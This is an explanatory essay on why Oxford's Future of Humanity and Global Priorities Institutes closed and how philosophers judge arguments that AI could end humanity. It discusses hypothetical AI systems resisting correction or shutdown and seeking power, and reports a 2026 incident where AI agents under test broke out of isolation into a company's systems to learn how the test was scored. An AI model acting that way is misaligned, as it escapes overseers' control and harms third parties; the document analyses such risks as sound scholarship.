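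Cherwell's headline about eugenics might lead readers to think that Oxford closed FHI because of its reputation, although the article also gives Bostrom's and Sandberg's explanations. Much of the damage to FHI's reputation came from an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the bluntness of that sentence, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear it. After he learned in January 2023 that Émile Torres had found the email and that someone was about to publish it, he released it himself with an apology. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quoted the original at length.

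In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said it had not represented his views even in 1996, when he apologised within a day. He blamed disparities in cognitive capacity partly on unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, but left the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups to people with more relevant knowledge. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it insensitive. Bostrom had mostly rejected his wording, when many readers presumably wanted him to reject the claim.

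The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he went back to work.

Ough's history is the fullest of these accounts and the only one that reports both sides' complaints in detail. But almost everyone who spoke to him about the friction had worked at FHI or sympathised with it. Several FHI staff said that relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, but Timpson chose not to comment. The faculty may have had good reasons for the freeze that it has never made public.

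### What the dates rule out

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the email surfaced two months later. Neither event can have started FHI's decline, because by then the institute had been under the freeze for about two years and had lost many of its staff.

Either could still have affected the end. To save the institute, FHI's senior staff discussed handing its management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. FTX's founder had seemed a promising source of money, and several FHI staff visited his base in the Bahamas in 2022. Any hope of funding from him ended that November.

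The email did more direct harm. While Bostrom was suspended, the university forbade him to contact his colleagues. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, and Ough heard that it refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had nobody who could negotiate for it for months of its last full year. The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. That may be true of the decision itself, but the suspension must have made a rescue harder.

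The causes that came early enough are less dramatic. FHI grew rapidly after the 2018 grant, the faculty got a new chair that same year, and small irritations had been accumulating for much longer. The hiring cuts that many universities made during the pandemic in 2020 also fit the dates, but such cuts would have ended when the university's finances recovered, and they would have affected GPI as well. Open Philanthropy made four grants to GPI between 2021 and 2023, so the faculty evidently did not forbid all its institutes from raising money.

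### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI and FHI shared a host, most of their supporters and, from 2021, a building on the edge of Oxford, where the Centre for Effective Altruism also had its offices. GPI was arguably closer to the FTX scandal, because William MacAskill, who advised FTX's charitable fund, held a post at GPI. Since GPI outlasted FHI, a dislike of effective altruism can't by itself explain why Oxford closed FHI when it did.

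The two institutes differed in how well they fitted into a university. FHI employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, and its people moved between insurance, biosecurity, computer science and the search for extraterrestrial life. GPI kept to philosophy, economics and, later, psychology. Economists and philosophers had published for decades on how to weigh the interests of future people, so a referee in either subject could judge a GPI paper without first deciding whether it belonged to a real discipline. Eva Vivalt, an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits Greaves with building a community of academics around GPI's questions.

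The Global Priorities Institute's own history also lists papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, all highly selective philosophy journals. GPI released working papers too, so other scholars could criticise an argument before a journal accepted it. The list makes GPI's record in economics look a little better than it was, because research affiliates with jobs elsewhere wrote the papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. But fourteen alumni of GPI's own programme for future doctoral students in economics went on to institutions such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT, whose economists had no obvious reason to favour GPI.

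Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers in *Mind*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Ethics* and *Analysis* between 1999 and 2011. From 2013 it lists none in those journals and four in *Global Policy*, whose readers are more likely to work on government than on ethics. The change was sensible for someone who wanted to influence decisions about technology, but it gave his colleagues in the faculty fewer chances to read him in the journals they respected most.

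GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025. Until then, FHI's closure had seemed to show that an institute could study humanity's distant future at Oxford if it behaved like a normal academic department. Ough noted in November 2024 that GPI had survived the same bureaucracy and was "less zany" and "more academically legible" than FHI. On the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the writer Gwern called GPI the closest thing to FHI that Oxford still had.

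GPI gave no reason for closing in its account of its own history, and neither it nor Oxford appears to have given one elsewhere. Its money may have run out, its leaders may have wanted to do something else, or the faculty may have decided against keeping it. Open Philanthropy had paid some of GPI's running costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, as well as through Oxford. This may have spared the faculty's administrators some work, but it also suggests that GPI could not rely on Oxford alone for its basic costs. Without a stated reason, GPI's closure is poor evidence for any view of the field's standing, though it does show that publishing in good journals was not enough to make an institute permanent.

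### Where the people and subjects went

AI companies took up some of the subjects FHI studied. Jan Leike spent time at FHI and later helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. He then led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and by 2024 he was at Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong, another FHI specialist in AI safety, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safer systems. These moves are good evidence that people who build AI value the skills FHI's researchers had. They are weaker evidence that those people value its philosophy, since a company can hire an engineer for his technical skill without caring about his views on the distant future.

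Fewer people from FHI are known to have gone into government. Several junior researchers worked temporarily on technology policy in government while FHI was open, and Ough says that others now work in government agencies, though he doesn't give numbers. FHI's biosecurity team also influenced official policy.

The governance team that left in 2021 became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation that Sandberg considers a great success. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. MacAskill is now at Forethought Research, another independent group, according to Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*.

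A few people stayed at Oxford. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. The school had been created with a gift from James Martin and had funded FHI in its early years. The university was therefore willing to employ one of FHI's best-known researchers on one of the institute's main subjects, provided that he worked in another department.

Not long before it closed, FHI started a programme on "digital minds", which studied whether AI systems could be conscious. Patrick Butlin was the lead author of a 2023 report from the programme. GPI lists him among its staff on papers from 2024 and 2025, so this work seems to have moved to the faculty shortly before GPI closed as well.

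### Whether the field still needed a philosophy faculty

Ord and his colleagues were hopeful about this dispersal. In the closing statement that Ord put on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute said that subjects that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" were now studied in AI companies, governments and specialised research centres. FHI had always meant to look after a neglected subject until others took it up, then move on to the next. On this reading, the closures show that the field had matured and no longer needed a philosophy faculty.

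This view has considerable merit. The governance team did better outside Oxford than it could have done under a hiring freeze, and Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. But most of his colleagues evidently disagreed at the time. They valued the association with Oxford and spent years looking for a way to stay, even though leaving would have freed them from the faculty's rules. That effort suggests they still needed the university.

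The hopeful reading also fits some subjects much better than others. AI companies will pay for research on making their products safe. It is harder to see who besides a university would pay, year after year, for research on whether the absence of future people would be a loss, or on how to reason about extremely small probabilities. These are also the questions on which the field most needs critics. Teruji Thomas of GPI, for example, disputed Bostrom, Sandberg and Ćirković's argument that a record without disasters can mislead survivors in his 2024 paper "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow". He and Bostrom's group had worked for the same faculty, where disagreeing in print is normal. A small non-profit with one main donor and an urgent mission may be less tolerant of such disagreement.

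The less hopeful reading is that the field never won the confidence of Oxford's philosophers. Ough quotes an Oxford academic from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in effective altruism either, although it was among the most successful pieces of applied philosophy in a century. Both sources were outside the faculty and were describing other people's opinions.

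The faculty's behaviour gives a more mixed picture. It housed FHI for 19 years, made Bostrom a professor in 2008, and took in GPI ten years later, when it already knew FHI well. It is unlikely to have accepted a second institute on related questions if it thought the whole subject worthless. Philosophers elsewhere, who had no administrative quarrel with either institute, accepted GPI's papers for their best journals. A referee only has to find a paper worth discussing, so they may have thought the conclusions wrong, but they treated the questions as serious philosophy.

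The second reading is probably right that FHI lost the faculty's goodwill, but there is little evidence that this happened because philosophers had examined its ideas and found them poor. Most of the known complaints were about administration. FHI was also easy for the faculty to do without. Its researchers did not have to teach, so few undergraduates would have missed them, and hardly any had permanent posts that the university would have found difficult to abolish. An ordinary department can survive even if some of its members do work their colleagues think is nonsense, because the university needs it for teaching.

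Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to find "friendly local translators", people who understand both the institute and its host and can explain each to the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Sandberg calls FHI's "very capable administrator", was well suited to this role. He left for Cambridge and became the first executive director of CSER, which is still part of the university there.

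## How outside philosophers judge the arguments that AI could end humanity

Oxford closed both institutes without publicly judging the arguments about AI that had made FHI famous. Other philosophers have assessed those arguments premise by premise, mostly in journals. Some find serious gaps, while others think the critics' objections fail. Several of these philosophers have worked for the centres or with their founders, so some are more clearly outsiders than others.

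### The standard argument

Philosophers state the argument in different ways, but most versions use something like these four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities, perhaps by a wide margin.
2. A system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to seek power and to resist correction.
4. People will build such systems before they know how to make them safe.

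If all four are true, people may lose control to a system whose goals exclude them, and humanity could die out or permanently lose its future.

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to kill people even without any hostility towards them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could make more paperclips out of their bodies. Bostrom calls the claim that intelligence can go with any goal the "orthogonality thesis", because the two vary independently, like axes at right angles. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

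Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain why developers who gave an AI system the wrong goal could not simply correct it. It is hard to say exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Developers who noticed the mistake would try to change the goal or shut the system down, but the system would have a reason to stop them, because it could not achieve its current goal if they succeeded.

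The conclusion is only that AI could end humanity, not that it will. If you give each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. A critic can therefore lower the estimated risk considerably by casting doubt on one premise without refuting it, but would need to cast far more doubt to make the danger small enough to ignore.

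Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the debate for the journal *Philosophy Compass* in 2024. They treat power-seeking and rapid self-improvement as separate arguments with different objections, so a reader can doubt one and accept the other. Philosophers' views range from rejecting the whole argument to accepting all of it. Bales worked at GPI, so the survey is not entirely the work of outsiders.

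### Whether AI will far exceed human abilities

The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Those who accept the "singularity hypothesis" expect this process to accelerate until AI systems are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans.

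In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve as quickly as the hypothesis predicts. He released the paper at GPI in 2022, two years before a journal published it, so he wrote it as a critic inside one of the centres.

He begins with how much growth the hypothesis requires. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates expect faster growth. On one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Growth like this seldom lasts. In 1960, when world population had been growing very fast, a well-known model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

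Thorstad thinks several things would slow a self-improving AI system. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers could eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but could not reduce the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. New factories take time to build, and transistors are already so small that quantum effects interfere with them.

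He also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement.

Bostrom's case for rapid growth rests on a simple equation:

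rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of it each further improvement takes. Suppose the system improves itself, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to I, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant and growth is linear. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether improvement gets easier or harder as systems get better.

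Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence of falling recalcitrance. He supposed that constant effort had doubled what computers could do about every eighteen months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also objects that doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence.

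The philosopher David Chalmers defended rapid growth with a different example, Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer when most people designed nothing important. Chalmers takes this to show that small gains in ability produce large gains in the systems people design. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it provides little evidence about whether the thousandth improvement would be as easy as the first.

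Evidence from 2026 weakens part of Thorstad's case. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since provided one. It estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from a few minutes for the best system of early 2023 to at least sixteen hours for one that METR tested in 2026, which is hard to describe as linear improvement. But most of the tasks involve software, companies increased their spending enormously over the same period, and METR considers its tests unreliable above sixteen hours. A few years of exponential growth also don't show that growth would continue until machines were thousands of times more able than people.

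AI systems also now do some of the work of improving AI, which Good had only imagined. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models led about a quarter of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from almost none in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. Even if it is accurate, AI could be doing more of the work without speeding up discovery. If ideas are getting harder to find, the company may need all the extra labour just to keep up its old pace. In a small independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. If AI's research judgement improves more slowly than its engineering, it could be one of Thorstad's bottlenecks.

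The new evidence weakens Thorstad's arguments far less than those of older sceptics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that machines would come near human abilities any time soon. Thorstad deliberately avoided relying on that claim.

The standard argument also doesn't need the singularity hypothesis, since its first premise doesn't specify a speed. Joseph Carlsmith wrote a version for Open Philanthropy in 2021 in which AI systems have more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and social influence. Thorstad welcomes such arguments but says their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, people have more time to learn and rival systems have more time to compete. If its powers are ordinary, proponents have to explain how it could use them to destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. And if the danger is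 distant, present research may be irrelevant to the systems that matter. Recent progress has largely removed the worry about distance, but not the need to explain how hacking and money would lead to extinction.

### Whether a highly intelligent system could keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the standard argument. An argument with this flaw can fail even if its premises are true, as in "Feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark." Vincent Müller knew the field well, having earlier surveyed AI researchers with its founder, Bostrom.

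They distinguish "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal, from "general" intelligence, which is the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. Instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, so on that reading the orthogonality thesis is true. But they think a system would need general intelligence to escape human control. Such a system could reconsider its goals, as people do, so it might not keep trying to make paperclips.

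Müller and Cannon compare a soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, because it deals only with what is on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and so reason about the world outside the game, as the general does. But if a superintelligent Go player could work out that killing everyone would help it win, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

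The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts himself among existential risk and AI safety researchers, wrote the fullest reply. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligent system could think about its goals, but argues that it could judge another goal only by the standard of its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It would almost always keep its present goal, and this would reflect its skill at pursuing that goal rather than a lack of intelligence.

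Häggström allows some exceptions. Suppose an even more powerful system threatened to destroy the paperclip maximiser and all the paperclips it could find, but offered to keep 10¹⁷ paperclips safe for ever if the maximiser changed its goal. The maximiser would agree, because agreeing would leave more paperclips. Häggström and two co-authors had already explored such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak version, that each such combination is possible in some environment. The exceptions refute only the strong version.

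Müller and Cannon also objected that the theory arbitrarily prevents the Go player from thinking some thoughts, such as "killing all humans has negative utility", while allowing others. Häggström answers that the system can consider that thought without accepting it. Intelligence also makes people less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games won, a system that cares only about Go will correctly conclude that killing everyone has neither positive nor negative utility.

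This reply works unless there is some goal that any sufficiently intelligent being would adopt. Häggström says this would be so only if there were objective moral truths, an intelligent system could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but admits that most of his reasoning fails if they are. Even then, humanity might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent system might turn us into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

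I find Häggström's reply persuasive against the charge that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning. But he acknowledges that he partly assumes what he needs to prove, because he starts with a system that has a fixed final goal. People may not have one, and current AI systems may not either, since their developers train them on text and feedback rather than programming in a goal such as "maximise paperclips".

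*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom showed only that an intelligent system could have a harmful goal, while people often argue as if he had shown that it probably would. Many things are possible that nobody needs to prepare for. To show that harmful goals are likely, defenders of the argument need evidence about which goals systems acquire in training, which philosophers can't supply by analysing concepts.

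The exchange was unusually cooperative. Müller and Häggström commented on drafts of each other's papers. Cannon posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, asking *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* in the hope that readers would catch anything he and Müller had missed. Müller and Cannon ended their paper by saying that they might be wrong and that the subject is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

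### Whether it would seek power

Many people's first objection is that a machine doesn't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this his main argument in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes his arguments at the time as the kind that occur to people when they first think about the subject and that already have well-known answers. He has since joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, though he says he is still very uncertain about the danger.

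Häggström's account of goals contains one such answer. He defines an AI system's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, and a system can act to achieve something without feeling any desire. A chess program moves its king out of danger whether or not it feels a desire to win. The objection therefore shows that words such as "want" may mislead us about what a machine is like, but not that its behaviour is safe.

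A better objection, made by the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues in 2023, is that a superintelligent system would depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, so self-preservation would give it a reason to protect humanity. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a system could probably get resources without people's help, for example by trading on financial markets, swaying public opinion or hacking. But money and influence don't make chips or repair machines, so the system would still depend on human workers, whether they knew it or not. Richards and colleagues therefore give a fairly good reason to expect no attack on humanity as a whole before machines can run mines, power stations and factories, but no reason to expect safety after that.

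Critics have also said that the claim can't be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that traces opposing views on AI risk to differences in their premises, compares the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky. Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk from AI contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence of events in which developers train a system on internet-connected computers, the system becomes aware of its surroundings, and it finds flaws in the security software that let it escape.

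Something like the later part of this sequence happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Gowers, who had not read much about the incident when he began his essay, found some aspects of it disturbing.

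The incident weakens the objection that power-seeking is untestable speculation. As far as investigators can tell, nobody told the agents to attack a company, but they did so as a means of doing well in the test, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The incident also bears on Müller and Cannon's argument, because the agents stepped outside their task, apparently without asking whether the task was worth it. This shows that a system at their level of ability can look beyond its immediate task without reconsidering its goal, but it doesn't show what a much more intelligent system would do.

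The incident also doesn't settle Thorstad's question about power. Breaking into a company requires far less power than killing eight billion people, and the agents did not permanently escape OpenAI's control. The incident gives someone who doubts that AI could ever do enough damage to end humanity no strong reason to change their mind, though it does give them a reason to take AI-assisted hacking seriously.

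### Whether people would build it anyway

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to fears of an evil and unstoppable computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a version of what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that people would have to make several mistakes before AI could destroy them, such as building a superintelligent system, giving it control of weapons and failing to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off, though he has since become more worried.

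Six of the paper's seven authors list only universities and a military academy as their employers. The seventh, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger that these critics play down. The paper is therefore not independent of the field, but it sets out each argument in numbered steps before criticising it, so readers can judge its reasoning for themselves.

Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligent system existed, because the system would expect people to try to switch it off and so would copy itself to other computers or make itself essential to power grids and banks. This is convincing if the system is that capable, but their case for that capability rests largely on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and on the self-improvement that Thorstad doubts. An off switch might work quite well against a system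 only somewhat more capable than people.

They find it more promising to stop before anyone builds such a system, but they see two obstacles. People may not recognise a dangerous system in time, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers understand little of how their systems work. Competition may also keep companies from stopping. No laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

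Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, so Schmidt was right that people would notice but perhaps too hopeful about how quickly. The company then paused some of its training for two weeks, and paused again in September after another incident. It also reportedly shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Companies can therefore stop, which Swoboda and colleagues had seen little reason to expect. But OpenAI paused voluntarily and only after something had gone wrong, and in July it was already running agents that it could not reliably confine. This lends some support to the premise that people will build such systems before they can make them safe.

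Another popular argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed or foolishness, so it would be enough to deal with those, and nobody needs to study a takeover by machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is either false or too general to be useful. Researchers who each behave sensibly might together produce something dangerous, for instance if someone combined their results without seeing the risk. A defender could call this carelessness too, but if every mistake with a technology counts as human weakness, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Somebody would still have to study how a disaster might happen to find out which weaknesses matter most.

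### Collapse without a takeover

The standard argument ends in a takeover, but AI might also ruin humanity gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative type to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

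She illustrates the accumulative type with a story set in 2040. By then, fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to get into people's lives and power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A handful of technology companies dominate AI, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. People could survive any one of these problems. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't work together because nobody trusts what anyone says. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

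No system in this story needs to be superintelligent, have a goal of its own or resist correction, so the objections of Thorstad and of Müller and Cannon don't apply to it. Kasirzadeh's method also resembles that of the reformers within the field.

The story's weak point is its ending, which doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Most countries' economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and survivors of the 2040 blackout would still have books, tools and farmland.

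A second objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict what they would add up to. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story. She recommends that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Such monitoring seems sensible even if the worst outcome is a severe recession. But a more realistic account isn't necessarily testable, and she agrees that researchers still need to model these interactions and find early signs of trouble.

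One part of her story became more plausible in 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company. But the break-in gives little evidence about whether such attacks would combine with unemployment and propaganda to cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh's account also matters for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. If present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, reducing them also helps prevent one. Swoboda and colleagues examine the complaint separately and find little evidence for it. For example, critics say that warnings about extinction attract investment to AI, but the more obvious cause of the almost eightfold rise in funding for generative AI in 2023 was the success of ChatGPT, which also prompted many of the warnings. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against fake videos and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite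 of what the critics feared.

These examples are few, and Swoboda and colleagues admit there could be some trade-offs. A regulator with a small staff can't do everything. But even if the complaint were entirely correct, it would justify talking less about extinction without giving any reason to think extinction is unlikely.

### How much it is worth to reduce the risk

Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide how much effort to put into reducing the danger rather than, say, fighting malaria. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad shows that a high risk of extinction can greatly weaken the longtermist case that even a tiny reduction in that risk is worth an astronomical amount. Longtermists who make this case might suppose that a higher risk strengthens it.

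Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that in every century there is the same risk, r, of extinction. Let W be the expected value of all the centuries to come. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, so:

W = (1 − r)(v + W)

It follows that v + W, the value of surviving this century, equals v/r. Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

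f × r × v/r = f × v

The result does not depend on the risk r. If r is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more danger, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

If the risk is 20% and is cut by a tenth, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. Surviving it is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only v, the value of a single century, which is large but not astronomical. A 20% risk is not an unusual assumption in the field. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) attributes a figure of nearly one in five to FHI.

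The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% now but falls to 0.1% in every later century. Surviving this century is worth 1,000v, so the same 10% cut gains 0.02 × 1,000v, or 20v, which is 200 times as much as before. Thorstad calls the belief that humanity faces high risk now but will soon be much safer the "time of perils" hypothesis. In this model, longtermists who think the present risk is high need that hypothesis to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

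The safe period also has to come soon. If the risk stayed at 20% for ten more centuries before falling to 0.1%, the gain would drop from 20v to about 2.2v. With twenty more centuries at 20%, the gain would be about 0.3v, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive until the risk fell.

A longtermist could object that later centuries may be worth more than this one, since more people may live in them. If each century were worth 10% more than the last and the risk stayed at 20%, the gain would rise only from 0.1v to about 0.17v. But if the value grew by 25% or more per century for ever, the total value would be infinite. Nothing grows for ever, but a population spreading through the galaxy might grow for a very long time. The simple result therefore depends on how fast the value of each century grows, as well as on the level of risk.

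The present danger still matters, since cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save, on average, about 160 million people now alive. But a government could not justify putting this reduction ahead of every other good cause by appealing to trillions of future people, unless it also had reason to expect that those people would be safe.

Longtermists have offered several reasons to expect existential risk to fall. People might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone, or they might become wiser as their technology became more powerful. Neither would obviously reduce the risk to one in a thousand per century, and a hostile AI system might still reach people on another planet. The most ambitious suggestion is that a superintelligent AI with good goals might prevent wars, plagues and the building of dangerous rivals. This depends on AI becoming extraordinarily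 powerful within a few centuries at most, and on people having learned to give it good goals. Those who accept Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement have less reason both to fear a sudden takeover and to expect AI to make humanity safe soon.

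## What extinction estimates and public warnings about AI are worth

Thorstad's calculations show what follows from a given risk of extinction, but the estimate of that risk has to come from elsewhere. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to use, and every published figure is a judgement. Some come from forecasters who followed a set procedure and others from one person writing online, but newspapers often report both in the same way.

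### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran what is probably the most systematic exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The other 89 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and disease.

Participants first estimated the chance of various disasters alone, then worked in teams, where they wrote down their reasons, read other people's and could revise their estimates. Forecasting contests normally pay people whose predictions prove accurate, but this cannot work for human extinction because nobody would be left to pay. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately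 predicted other participants' forecasts. People who predict these forecasts well know what informed people think, but informed people can all be wrong. The organisers hope to learn over the coming decades whether people with this skill also predict the distant future accurately.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, they were 9% and 20%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

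*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates, although participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. If they had thought the other group was as well informed as they were, their estimates should have moved closer together.

Two details in the full report, which readers pointed out in comments on the institute's announcement, give reason to doubt the experts' figure. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who already took extinction seriously were probably more willing to spend months discussing it, so the 3% may be higher than a random sample of AI specialists would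 have given.

The superforecasters' record gives only limited support to their figure, because it comes from questions, mostly on politics and economics, that resolved within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

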